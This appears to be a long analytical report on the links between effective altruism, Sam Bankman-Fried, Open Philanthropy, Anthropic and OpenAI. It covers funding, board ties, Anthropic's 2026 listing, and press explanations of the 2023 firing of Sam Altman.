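Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that Kaplan should have let him show the jury that his investments were sound and that people would get their money back. A federal appeals court in New York rejected this argument on 12 June 2026 and upheld his conviction and 25-year sentence. In an opinion quoted in ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), the judges wrote that prosecutors did not have to prove he meant anyone to lose money. They said he had defrauded customers "as soon as" he moved their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return" it.

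ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reported that a judge had refused Bankman-Fried a new trial in April and that he applied for a presidential pardon the week he lost his appeal. On 10 September he asked the Supreme Court to take the case. According to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, he asked whether prosecutors in such cases may use evidence of victims' losses and whether an $11 billion forfeiture order is an unconstitutional fine. The government's reply was due on 16 November, and in late October the court's docket listed no date for deciding whether to hear the case.

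### The Anthropic shares

Bankman-Fried's investment in Anthropic looks like the best evidence for his claim that his investments were sound. In 2022 he put $500 million into the company, then about a year old. In 2024 the bankruptcy estate sold the whole stake, by then just under 8% of Anthropic, for about $1.3 billion, more than two and a half times what he had paid.

The 8% stake would be worth far more now. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put Anthropic's value at about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, 19 November 2026. The estate would have owned less than 8% of that, because Anthropic issued a great many new shares between 2024 and 2026, which reduced the percentage each existing holder owned (dilution). It raised $81 billion in the listing alone, about 5% of its value at the issue price.

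Suppose that dilution had cut the holding in half, from 8% to 4%:

0.08 × 0.5 × $1,750 billion = $70 billion

That is more than fifty times what the estate received. With no dilution, the figure would be $140 billion, and if a quarter of the original percentage had survived, it would be $35 billion. Even 0.5% of the company would have covered the $8 billion that customers were missing.

The investment did extremely well, but that doesn't help Bankman-Fried's defenders much. FTX needed cash in November 2022, when customers were asking for their deposits and nobody would have paid anything like the later price for shares in a young private company. The estate sold because its job was to repay creditors, and keeping the shares would have meant gambling with their money a second time. The later price also depended on four years of AI progress, which customers had never agreed to bet on.

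### The reviews and Lewis's defence

Many reviewers thought that Bankman-Fried had fooled Lewis. Roberts (2023) wrote in *Fortune*'s *'Going Infinite' review* that Lewis had incredible access but "got played by his own protagonist". The New York Times' *Even Michael Lewis Can't Make a Hero Out of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023) noted that Lewis's books usually offer an unsung hero to root for, and found him "unusually flummoxed" this time.

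Heicklen criticized Lewis more specifically for letting Bankman-Fried hide behind probabilities. When $4 million of the cryptocurrency Ripple went missing in Alameda's early days, Bankman-Fried said there was an 80% chance it would turn up, and Lewis never asked where the 80% came from. Lewis could have written down such forecasts and checked how often they came true.

She also noticed that the people who talked most got the largest parts. Singh's name appears about 90 times in the book. Gabe Bankman-Fried, who ran the group that handled much of his brother's political spending, appears 14 times and is quoted once, saying that the two weren't close growing up. Wang says almost nothing in the book but testified fluently at the trial. This is a serious flaw for a history of effective altruism, because cautious people in the movement had good reason to avoid a journalist after November 2022.

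In a review of some 30,000 words, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and former Jane Street trader, treated the anecdotes in *Going Infinite* as signs of dishonesty that Lewis had faithfully recorded but failed to recognise. This is a good way to use the book, because Lewis included a great deal that damages his subject, such as a remark that the main job requirement for FTX's directors was a willingness to sign documents at three in the morning.

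Zeke Faux, a Bloomberg reporter, published a rival book, *Number Go Up*, a few weeks before Lewis's. Faux had set out to investigate Tether, the company behind a digital token meant to always be worth a dollar, and he wrote about the crypto industry and the people it had hurt. He had watched Lewis interview Bankman-Fried on stage in the Bahamas in April 2022 and thought the questions embarrassingly flattering. Faux admitted that he had missed the fraud too. His book better explains how an industry with so few controls let someone like Bankman-Fried prosper, while Lewis writes much more about what Bankman-Fried and his colleagues believed.

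Lewis defended himself on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* the weekend before the trial. He said FTX wasn't a Ponzi scheme because it had a real and profitable business. He thought it would still be making money if nobody had cast doubt on it. He also expected the lawyers on each side to tell the jury a simpler story than his.

Lewis had a point about the business, since FTX did earn real fees from trading. But the run ruined FTX only because Alameda had spent customers' deposits. An exchange that still has its deposits can survive a loss of confidence by returning them. Bankman-Fried was still making much the same argument as Lewis on 20 October 2026, when he told *The Economist* in prison that the collapse had been "a run on the bank".

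### AI safety in the book

On the first pages, Lewis explains that Bankman-Fried needed "infinity dollars" because he wanted to deal with the biggest threats to life on earth, including an artificial intelligence that turned on mankind. The book's main contribution to the story of AI safety is to show how a man who believed in such threats could always find a use for more money, and so had no reason to stop taking risks.

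Lewis also shows how few people decided where the money went. FTX's philanthropic wing had four employees, including Avital Balwit, who had turned down a Rhodes scholarship, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had entered Columbia University at 15 and later declined a place at Yale Law School. Nick Beckstead was their boss, and Lewis calls MacAskill their "spiritual guru". They were trying to reduce risks whose odds, as Lewis says, no one knows. Heicklen, who works on such risks and has held a job that FTX's foundation paid for, agreed that this made waste hard to detect. It might take decades to learn whether a project to find talented people had been worthwhile, and in the meantime it could look much like self-indulgence.

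Lewis writes much less about AI itself. Bankman-Fried's boldest political bet, Carrick Flynn's campaign for Congress in Oregon, was about pandemics. He also wanted to give Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, $15 million to $30 million to help defeat candidates loyal to Donald Trump, whom he ranked with pandemics and AI as a danger. Lewis introduces effective altruism through Singer, Ord and MacAskill, and longtermism only when he reaches the Future Fund. He writes little about the rationalists, who had spent years arguing that AI was the greatest risk. He also doesn't convey that FTX supplied less than a third of what it and Open Philanthropy together gave to AI safety in 2022.

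The $500 million for Anthropic was about sixteen times as large as those FTX grants. Lewis mentions it as one of several things Bankman-Fried was spending money on at the time, along with politics and a possible stake in Twitter. He doesn't dwell on why someone who feared AI would finance a company building it. Of the two young grantmakers he sketched, Aschenbrenner soon went to work at OpenAI and Balwit at Anthropic.

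## Reporting on ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Balwit's path from an effective altruist grantmaker to an AI company was common. Reporters have cited moves like it, along with grants, investments and a marriage, to argue that the movement and the industry are closely connected. Nearly all the ties they describe are real, and many have been public for years, but people disagree about what the ties prove.

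Some of the coverage draws conclusions about a company's present from its origin. Torres, for example, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and points out that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the first effective altruists. But knowing who invested in a company in 2021 is not enough to tell whether its staff now think of themselves as effective altruists, or who can overrule whom.

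### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, spread over three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit a little over a year old. Karnofsky joined its board, and later said the seat was meant to let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time.

Open Philanthropy disclosed the personal connections before reporters wrote about them. Its public write-up of the OpenAI grant said that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that in August 2017 the organization generally stopped publishing such disclosures and removed most of the old ones from its website, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees.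 It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that mattered to the case for a grant. An outsider therefore can't easily tell whether the OpenAI grant was unusual.

The grant and the board seat came together, but "bought a seat" may be the wrong description. In a thread on the movement's forum, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant wrote that young organisations normally offer seats to major backers, and that Sam Altman had been inviting Open Philanthropy to join, with no hard feelings if it declined. Another cautioned that it is "pretty tough" to establish what difference any one director made.

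OpenAI's later conduct suggests that the seat let Karnofsky give his views but gave him little power over decisions. While he was on the board, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, more than thirty times the grant. He may have supported or opposed those decisions, but a funder that controlled OpenAI would probably not have let a much richer partner take its place. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, two years before it fired Altman. He has since acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world on balance. If they are right, the grant may mainly have helped a company that the movement came to fear.

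### Why Anthropic's founders left

Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI in December 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year. Journalist Kevin Roose interviewed more than 150 people for an account in *The Atlantic* in September 2026 and traced the split mainly to Amodei's distrust of OpenAI's leaders. 龙 summarised Roose's findings for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*.

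The trouble began in 2017, when Elon Musk was withdrawing and OpenAI needed money. Five of Roose's sources said that two of OpenAI's leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, devised a "Countries Plan" to auction the rights to its future technology among governments. They reasoned that governments would eventually seize anything so important to national security, so OpenAI might as well be paid for it. That December, Amodei wrote to them that the plan would worsen an arms race and could lead to human rights abuses. OpenAI told *The Atlantic* that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling the technology to any country.

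Later grievances were more personal, and Amodei began recording times he believed Altman had misled him. During private testing of GPT-3, he asked Altman for the list of approved customers, then said he had found a longer one that Altman hadn't mentioned. In the negotiations with Microsoft, he fought for OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project and help it instead, but Altman told him Microsoft would not agree.

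A person could object to any of this without being an effective altruist, but Amodei's fear of AI helps explain why he thought it serious enough to leave OpenAI over. In *Gods and Demons*, Karen Hao argues that he saw Altman's habits as worse than the usual scheming of a Silicon Valley executive because he believed humanity's fate could depend on them.

Amodei worried about AI before the movement existed. *Quem é Dario Amodei, o CEO da Anthropic*, a profile by four New York Times reporters that ran in Brazil's Estadão, draws on interviews with more than two dozen of his friends, classmates and colleagues. It reports that in 2007, as a 24-year-old physics student at Princeton, he told a friend that people had to build AI the right way or they were finished. He had just read Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and was following Overcoming Bias, a blog that discussed whether AI could wipe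 out humanity, and GiveWell's online discussions of charity. He therefore met the ideas of the rationalists and the charity evaluators at about the same time, two years before Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. The movement did not have to persuade him about AI, though Torres may be right to count him among the first effective altruists.

The same profile concludes that these ideas convinced Amodei that only he and like-minded technologists could be trusted to build the technology. That conclusion is based on accounts from friends and colleagues, some of whom had since grown apart from him. It also fits poorly with his public calls for governments to regulate AI and, in September 2026, for companies to slow down, unless he thinks those measures would leave Anthropic ahead.

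### Anthropic's first investors

The early investors are the easiest tie to verify because the company named them. On 28 May 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, the AI safety donor who had also lent money to Alameda. Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, James McClave and former Google head Eric Schmidt also took part. Anthropic did not disclose how much each investor contributed.

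Bankman-Fried led the next round, of $580 million, in 2022. Taking the usual figure of $500 million for his investment, his share of the money from both rounds was:

$500 million ÷ ($124 million + $580 million) ≈ 71%

Tallinn's and Moskovitz's money was in addition to that, so it is fair to say that donors in and around the movement provided most of Anthropic's early funding.

Their reasons for investing differed. Tallinn's policy has been to invest in start-ups and give away the proceeds, so his investment was a way to fund AI safety work elsewhere. He may also have seen it as a chance to have a more careful company at the front of the field. A lead investor in a first round usually has some influence over the founders, but the 2021 announcement gives no sign that Tallinn acquired any power to direct them.

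The early investors' money also became a much smaller share of Anthropic's funding. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among its largest private investors by the time of the listing, which raised roughly a hundred times as much as the company's first two rounds combined.

### Friends, family and staff

Shultz, who wrote a hostile newsletter on the listing, collected the personal ties from the Times's reporting. Amodei became involved with GiveWell in 2008 and became good friends with Karnofsky. In a 2010 guest post for GiveWell, he described deciding whether to give $10,000 to a group that fought tuberculosis in adults or one that vaccinated African children. He had leaned towards the tuberculosis group because he thought an adult's death "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse" than an infant's, but he later changed his mind. Shultz finds such calculations repellent, though anyone choosing between the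 two charities has to make a similar comparison, even if they don't state it.

In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Jared Kaplan, another of Anthropic's founders, once shared a car with Amodei to an event for doctoral students, and that they spent the drive discussing which charities did the most good. Several future founders later lived together in San Francisco, where they reportedly took a strong interest in effective altruism.

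Daniela Amodei married Karnofsky, and their 2017 wedding website described them as "both excited about effective altruism". The relationship created a conflict of interest over the OpenAI grant, since Karnofsky was helping to fund his future brother-in-law's employer. It explains why the two organisations' leaders listened to each other, but not who persuaded whom or whether they already agreed.

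A decision at Anthropic is better evidence of influence. In 2023 the company promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it could make them safe. It later removed the firm commitment. Huxiu's *Anthropic伪人公司* (2026), a long Chinese feature on the company, reports that Kaplan argued that stopping its own training would help nobody, and that Karnofsky, who had by then joined the staff, acknowledged pushing for the change. This is the clearest case of a leading effective altruist changing Anthropic's policy. Because the change loosened a rule that many safety advocates wanted to keep, it counts against the view that the movement is using the company to slow AI down.

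Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, made the same move in 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that after nearly seven years at the funder he was going to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and its "constitution", which sets out how Claude should behave. A few sentences in such a document could affect how millions of people experience Claude. Carlsmith showed the essay to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, but stressed that he spoke only for himself.

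Moves like Carlsmith's can let the movement and the company influence each other. A former grantmaker may bring the movement's ideas into a company, but the company also gains someone who might otherwise have criticised it from outside. A reporter would have to compare what people like Carlsmith wrote before and after they moved to tell which happened, and nobody who covered the listing seems to have tried.

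Journalists have generally paid more attention to the marriage than to formal positions, although the positions carry more power. Luke Muehlhauser, who made grants on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. In 2023 the company also set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect some of its directors. The first five trustees included Zachary Robinson, then running Effective Ventures' American arm, Christiano, and Jason Matheny, the early writer on extinction risk. They could affect who governed the company, but trustees are supposed to serve the trust's purpose rather than their employers, and choosing a director gives them much less control than instructing one would.

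### Hao's "Gods and Demons"

Karen Hao made these ties part of a larger argument about belief and power. Her chapter opens in San Francisco, where she once worked at a start-up that threw away uneaten catered food while homeless people lived on the surrounding streets. In her view, the tech industry had learned to promise a better world while ignoring the problems nearby. She argues that effective altruism suited the industry perfectly because it gave people a rigorous-sounding reason to focus on the far future and a moral reason to get rich.

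Hao takes the movement's arithmetic as an example. In a 2013 paper, MacAskill estimated that someone who took a lucrative job and gave generously would do forty times as much good as someone who went to work for a charity. The donor would pay for two charity workers, at charities ten times as cost-effective. The person who took the charity job, meanwhile, would add only half of what they seemed to, because someone else would have done the rest:

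2 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40

Hao calls the numbers arbitrary, and the result does depend heavily on them. MacAskill thought his figures conservative, but most of the result comes from his assumption that the donor's charities are ten times as good as the one the worker would have joined. If they are no better, the result falls from forty to four.

Hao argues that the same way of thinking made rogue AI one of the movement's priorities. Many of the safety-minded researchers at OpenAI were early effective altruists, and their belief in this danger helped cause the 2020 split, which she calls "The Divorce".

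As Open Philanthropy and Bankman-Fried spent more on AI safety, people joined the field from conviction or because it offered jobs. Online forums encouraged them to work at the leading AI companies and influence them from within. These recruits filled jobs at Anthropic and replaced the safety staff who had left OpenAI. They also spread insider terms such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will end in catastrophe. Hao writes that effective altruists in Silicon Valley mostly worked with, lived with and dated one another, and she links this insularity to a growing number of allegations of sexual harassment and abuse.

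After FTX collapsed, many people dropped the effective altruist label, but their networks and ideas survived. Meanwhile, opponents had started effective accelerationism, or e/acc, largely as a joke about effective altruism, and it became a serious demand for the fastest possible progress. The two sides became known as Doomers and Boomers, and some people saw Anthropic as the Doomers' champion and OpenAI as the Boomers'. Hao thinks they were "preaching from the same bible". Both treated extremely powerful AI as more or less inevitable, and both claimed the moral authority to control it.

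The most persuasive part of the chapter is about how safety research made OpenAI rich. Scaling laws, which predict how models improve as they grow, began as a safety project. So did reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it, and work on generating computer code. OpenAI built its commercial products on all three. The researchers strongly influenced what the company could make but had much less influence over what it then did. Many came to feel that Altman had turned their work against their values.

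Hao is less careful about Open Philanthropy. She quotes a 2018 TED Talk in which MacAskill named global health, factory farming and existential risks, then writes that Open Philanthropy increased its funding for "the key issue areas that MacAskill had recommended". By the time of the talk, Karnofsky had already made AI a priority and the OpenAI grant was a year old. Open Philanthropy had also given MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, $500,000 in 2016 and in 2017 promised it another $3.75 million.

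MacAskill had recommended work on extinction risks before 2018, so the dates alone don't settle the matter. But Open Philanthropy did not simply take the movement's advice. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* explains that Open Philanthropy had kept its first grant to MIRI small because it was unconvinced by the institute's approach to AI safety and found the quality of the institute's research hard to judge. From 2019 it also employed Carlsmith and others to test its beliefs about AI, which one early summary condensed to "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". They wanted even someone who distrusted the organisation to be able to follow the reasoning and object to it, much as anyone can check GiveWell's case for malaria nets. Their reports came too late to explain the first grants, and a funder investigating its own priorities has some reason to find them sound.

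Hao has better evidence for saying that the movement's general method guided these grants. Karnofsky had credited effective altruists with helping to change his mind, and he shared their habit of comparing causes by scale and neglect. But MacAskill told his TED audience that he "and others in the effective altruism community" had "converged" on the three areas. Open Philanthropy was the largest of those others, so he may have been describing its choices as much as shaping them.

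Two years before Hao's book, Kevin Roose looked at much the same evidence and took a kinder view. For "Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism" (*The New York Times*, July 2023), he spent several weeks visiting Anthropic. He expected start-up optimism but met employees who kept talking about how their work could go wrong. He thought no other major AI company embodied effective altruism so fully, citing its early hires and funding from Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. Staff told him that they had to build powerful models to study their dangers, and that less careful people would otherwise lead the field. Roose came to think the tech industry could use a little more of their worry.

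Hao and Roose agree about where Anthropic came from but disagree about whether its founders' fear makes the company more careful or gives it a reason to keep building. Roose's visit was a good way to learn how employees felt, though the company had invited him and was preparing to release a product at the time. He could learn little there about what Anthropic would do when caution put it at a disadvantage. The later change to its safety policy gives Hao's view some support, but it doesn't prove the fear was insincere, since someone who truly believed a rival would be worse might make the same choice.

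### Anthropic's denials

Later that July, Dario Amodei said on a New York Times podcast that he did not consider himself an effective altruist, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". In 2025, Daniela Amodei said in *Wired* that she was "not the expert on effective altruism", didn't identify with the terminology, and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term".

Shultz thinks both siblings are "full of it". Daniela's statement is certainly misleading about how well she knows the movement, because she married one of its best-known figures and their wedding website mentioned it. Dario's is easier to defend, because he admitted his sympathy. Both may still be telling the truth about whether they identify with the movement. Someone excited by effective altruism in 2017 might not have been by 2025, particularly after Bankman-Fried made the name embarrassing. But they may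 equally have kept the beliefs and dropped a label that had become bad for business, and readers can't tell which from an interview.

Many others were dropping the label too. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the movement's forum, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now call themselves only "people working on AI safety". In its account, they thank the movement for pointing them to the right problem and say they will take it from here. The post presents this as a danger. The shift also makes reporting harder, because asking Anthropic's staff whether they are effective altruists will miss some people who still hold the movement's ideas, while counting everyone who fears AI would include many who never joined.

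Shultz relies partly on how employees treat their money. Anthropic encourages new staff to commit some of their shares to charity, and the journalist Jasmine Sun, who spoke to dozens of employees before the listing, found that when they talked about the money, it was mostly about where to donate it. That is unusual at a tech company and clearly owes something to effective altruism. But plenty of rich people give to charity without being effective altruists, and the causes the staff eventually fund will be better evidence of their beliefs than the fact that they give.

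### The listing

Anthropic's offering on 19 November valued the company at $1.5 trillion, a record for a new listing. Nolan (2026) reported in the *Fortune* article *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the first day's gains had not lasted and the company's value had slipped closer to $1 trillion by 28 November.

The seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, which Pollard valued at $112 billion at the offering price. Their combined holding was therefore:

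$112 billion ÷ 0.80 = $140 billion

$140 billion ÷ $1,500 billion ≈ 9%

Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes. Huxiu found in the company's prospectus that Anthropic had issued a single special share to Founder LLC, which the seven run together. If they agree, they can outvote all other shareholders combined on anything that goes to an ordinary shareholder vote.

The Times reported that all seven Anthropic founders had moved in rationalist and effective altruist circles, which is the strongest evidence for the claim that people from the movement control the company. But nobody else in the movement controls the founders. Neither the Centre for Effective Altruism nor Coefficient Giving can remove them. According to Huxiu, the founders can also revoke their pledge to donate, which would be worth about $75 billion if Anthropic were valued at $1 trillion.

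The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new public benefit fund, and many employees could become large donors. Most of them can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, so it is not yet clear whose causes will benefit from the listing.

### The break with safety advocates

While the founders celebrated in New York, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful ones without human direction. Nolan found that prominent members of the AI safety movement, once among the company's closest allies, had openly broken with it in the months before the listing.

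She quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a body that sets safety standards for AI companies, as saying that "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed". That could be true even if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, because the company furthest ahead could be the first to build something it can't control. But Adler gave no numbers, and the views of the researchers he knows, or of a hundred protesters, can't show how most of the field feels.

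Nolan also spoke to three former Anthropic employees and two other people familiar with the company, who described a struggle to preserve its concern for safety as it grew. Most of the early staff had come from the AI safety movement, and many from effective altruism. The company now employs more than 5,000 people. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company still wanted to start a "race to the top" by proving that a careful company could succeed, which would push others to compete on safety.

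Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who reviewed *Going Infinite*, had given a more mixed verdict a few weeks earlier. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credited the company with taking bold stands that required real sacrifice and with having a relatively strong, though still inadequate, safety culture. He was unhappy about a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted to regulate AI. It would have overridden so many state laws that he wasn't sure it was better than no bill at all. On the movement's own forum, members had also accused Anthropic of quietly abandoning safety commitments and lobbying against strong regulation.

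One of the protesters was Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had quit Anthropic in September, saying that its work endangered humanity. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who dislikes such warnings, thought the press had missed the real story. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he argued that Coxon had feared AI long before he worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, and that an effective altruist network had helped publicise his resignation. But he accepted that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt. Coxon also left two months before his shares were due to vest, a financial sacrifice that makes a stunt less likely.

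If Goertzel is right about Coxon's background, some of Anthropic's founders came from the same network as a man who protested outside their office on the day they became multibillionaires. People from the same network can disagree completely about whether anyone should be building these systems. Hao's comparison of the Doomers and the Boomers also fits the protesters badly, because they were demanding that nobody build such systems, themselves included.

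Williams attacked the movement from the other direction on the same day, arguing in *AI Frontiers* that it had grown too close to AI companies to stop them and too open to handing the future to AI. He said "humanists" should now lead the opposition. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had warned in the same magazine that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a universe full of happy machines. Both writers fear AI, so their criticism is further evidence that the AI safety movement and effective altruism are not a single group.

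Nolan's reporting is evidence against part of Williams's argument, since some people with roots in AI safety are now among Anthropic's fiercest opponents. It is weaker evidence against the charge about the movement's institutions. Since OpenAI's crisis in 2023, some effective altruists had said that their colleagues were too friendly with AI companies and too eager to work for them. By the time Anthropic went public, the movement's largest funder depended on the fortune of an early Anthropic investor, that funder's co-founder worked at the company, and charities were preparing for donations from its staff. A charity director who hopes for one of those donations next spring has a good reason to avoid the protests, whatever they think of the company.

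## The firing of Sam Altman told as an effective altruist plot

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors but giving no examples. On Monday Microsoft announced it was hiring him, and hundreds of OpenAI employees threatened to follow. He got his job back less than five days after the firing, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

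The board's silence left journalists to find a reason, and many of them settled on effective altruism.

### The first week's explanation

*OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) linked the crisis to the movement by the Monday morning after the firing, and noted that Sam Bankman-Fried's start-up, FTX, had collapsed the previous November. *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split*, in *The Economist*, presented the quarrel as part of a wider split between "doomers" and "boomers", and linked many of the doomers to effective altruism. An explainer in *Gulf Times* contrasted the commercial ambitions of Altman and Microsoft with the fears of directors who worried that AI could one day wipe out humanity.

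*The Wall Street Journal* made the claim most directly on 22 November, in *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley* (McMillan and Seetharaman, 2023). According to its subheading, the firing was a sign of the movement's power and of its wish to slow AI down, while Altman's return "marked its limits". Four days later, Spiked's *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism* (2023) cited the Journal's account of followers living together or starting businesses together, and concluded that the movement was a cult.

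Altman's side was promoting the same explanation. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026), a *New Yorker* investigation, reported that Altman's crisis adviser Chris Lehane has insisted that rogue "effective altruists" staged a coup. Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI director, told Microsoft's chief executive that the cause might be "effective-altruism craziness". A story about zealots was much more useful to Altman that week than one about questions over his honesty, though this doesn't prove that any reporter got the idea from his side.

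The argument that effective altruism led the board to fire Altman doesn't establish the board's motive. Even if some directors had ties to effective altruism and effective altruists fear advanced AI, the directors could have acted for some other reason, and they had given a different one themselves. The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* used religious language in its headline, but quoted a board statement that blamed Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency.

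### Which directors had ties to the movement

Two of the four board members who fired Altman had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, had worked at Open Philanthropy, whose grant to OpenAI had come with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had been a trustee of the British arm of Effective Ventures. Neither Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, nor Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was known as an effective altruist.

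The board had six members, including Altman and his ally Greg Brockman, so a majority against Altman required all four other members. Toner and McCauley could not have removed him by themselves.

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman the longest. Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025 as part of Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever says he had considered the removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. He was waiting for a time when "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam".

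Departures from the board gave him that chance. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12*, the board once had nine members, at least five of them loyal to Altman, and three of his allies left without being replaced. The four directors who voted to fire him were a majority of the remaining six but would have been outvoted on a board of nine. Explaining the firing by the directors' beliefs leaves this out, since the same four people with the same beliefs could not have removed Altman a year earlier.

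Sutskever is also unlikely to have joined a plot led by Toner. He testified that he had dealt with her and McCauley only infrequently in 2023. That October Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, and Sutskever thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. At one point he supported removing her from the board.

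Many effective altruists do fear AI, but that fear doesn't distinguish the directors who fired Altman from Altman himself. Farrow and Marantz recalled that OpenAI's founders, including Altman, had said that AI might be the most dangerous invention in human history. Effective altruists also disagreed about whether AI companies had to slow down, and many of them worked at those companies.

### What the directors objected to

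The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. They found that the previous board fired Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down, not because of worries about product safety, the company's finances or how fast it was developing AI. The lawyers thought the board had acted within its powers but too quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

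This is the most direct evidence against the Journal's explanation, though OpenAI has never released the full report. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, because a finding that its directors had thought its products unsafe would have been very damaging. Farrow and Marantz found that the two new directors who oversaw the review, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, had joined the board after close conversations with Altman. He had texted Microsoft's chief executive to suggest both men and to propose that "bret handles the investigation". But reviewers biased towards Altman would have had little reason to confirm that the directors distrusted him, or that their original statement had given their reasons accurately.

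Toner and McCauley gave much the same reason. *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (Techlife News, 2024) quoted their joint statement that they had told the investigators about "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight". Two months later, Toner gave examples on The TED AI Show podcast, in the episode *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. In October 2023, she said, two executives told the board that they couldn't trust him either, used the phrase "psychological abuse", and sent screenshots.

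Toner said that the firing had to do with Altman lying to other directors to get her off the board over her paper, not with the paper's substance. Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, described the lie in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman. According to Mowshowitz's summary of an excerpt, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave, but McCauley had said no such thing. Hagey also reported that Altman claimed OpenAI's internal safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4, and that Toner found it had approved only one.

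Hagey's excerpt appeared in the same newspaper that had blamed a "fervent belief" sixteen months earlier, and it still opened with the investor Peter Thiel warning Altman over dinner that effective altruists had taken over his company. Mowshowitz complained that hurried readers would take this as the explanation for the firing, when the rest of the piece was about Altman's conduct. He is partisan, since he fears AI and had rejected the effective altruist explanation from the start, but nearly all the incidents he lists from Hagey's reporting concern honesty and management.

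Karen Hao's emphasis changed in a similar way. In the week of the firing, she and Charlie Warzel published "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI" in *The Atlantic*. Willison (2023), a programmer blogging at the time, thought it strongly supported the theory that the firing arose from a dispute over commercial speed and cautious research. In *Empire of AI*, Hao gave much more space to what Sutskever and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told the directors about Altman himself.

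### The testimony

The main participants had testified under oath by the time Musk's case reached a jury in spring 2026. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, reported that Toner testified there was "no one single cause" for the firing but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley described "buckets of concerns" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Altman denied being dishonest.

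Toner and McCauley had good reason to prefer this account, because firing Altman for lying sounds more responsible than firing him in a panic about AI. Sutskever is a better witness. Within days he had changed sides and signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return. When he testified, he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. He nevertheless confirmed that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and had wanted them to fire Altman.

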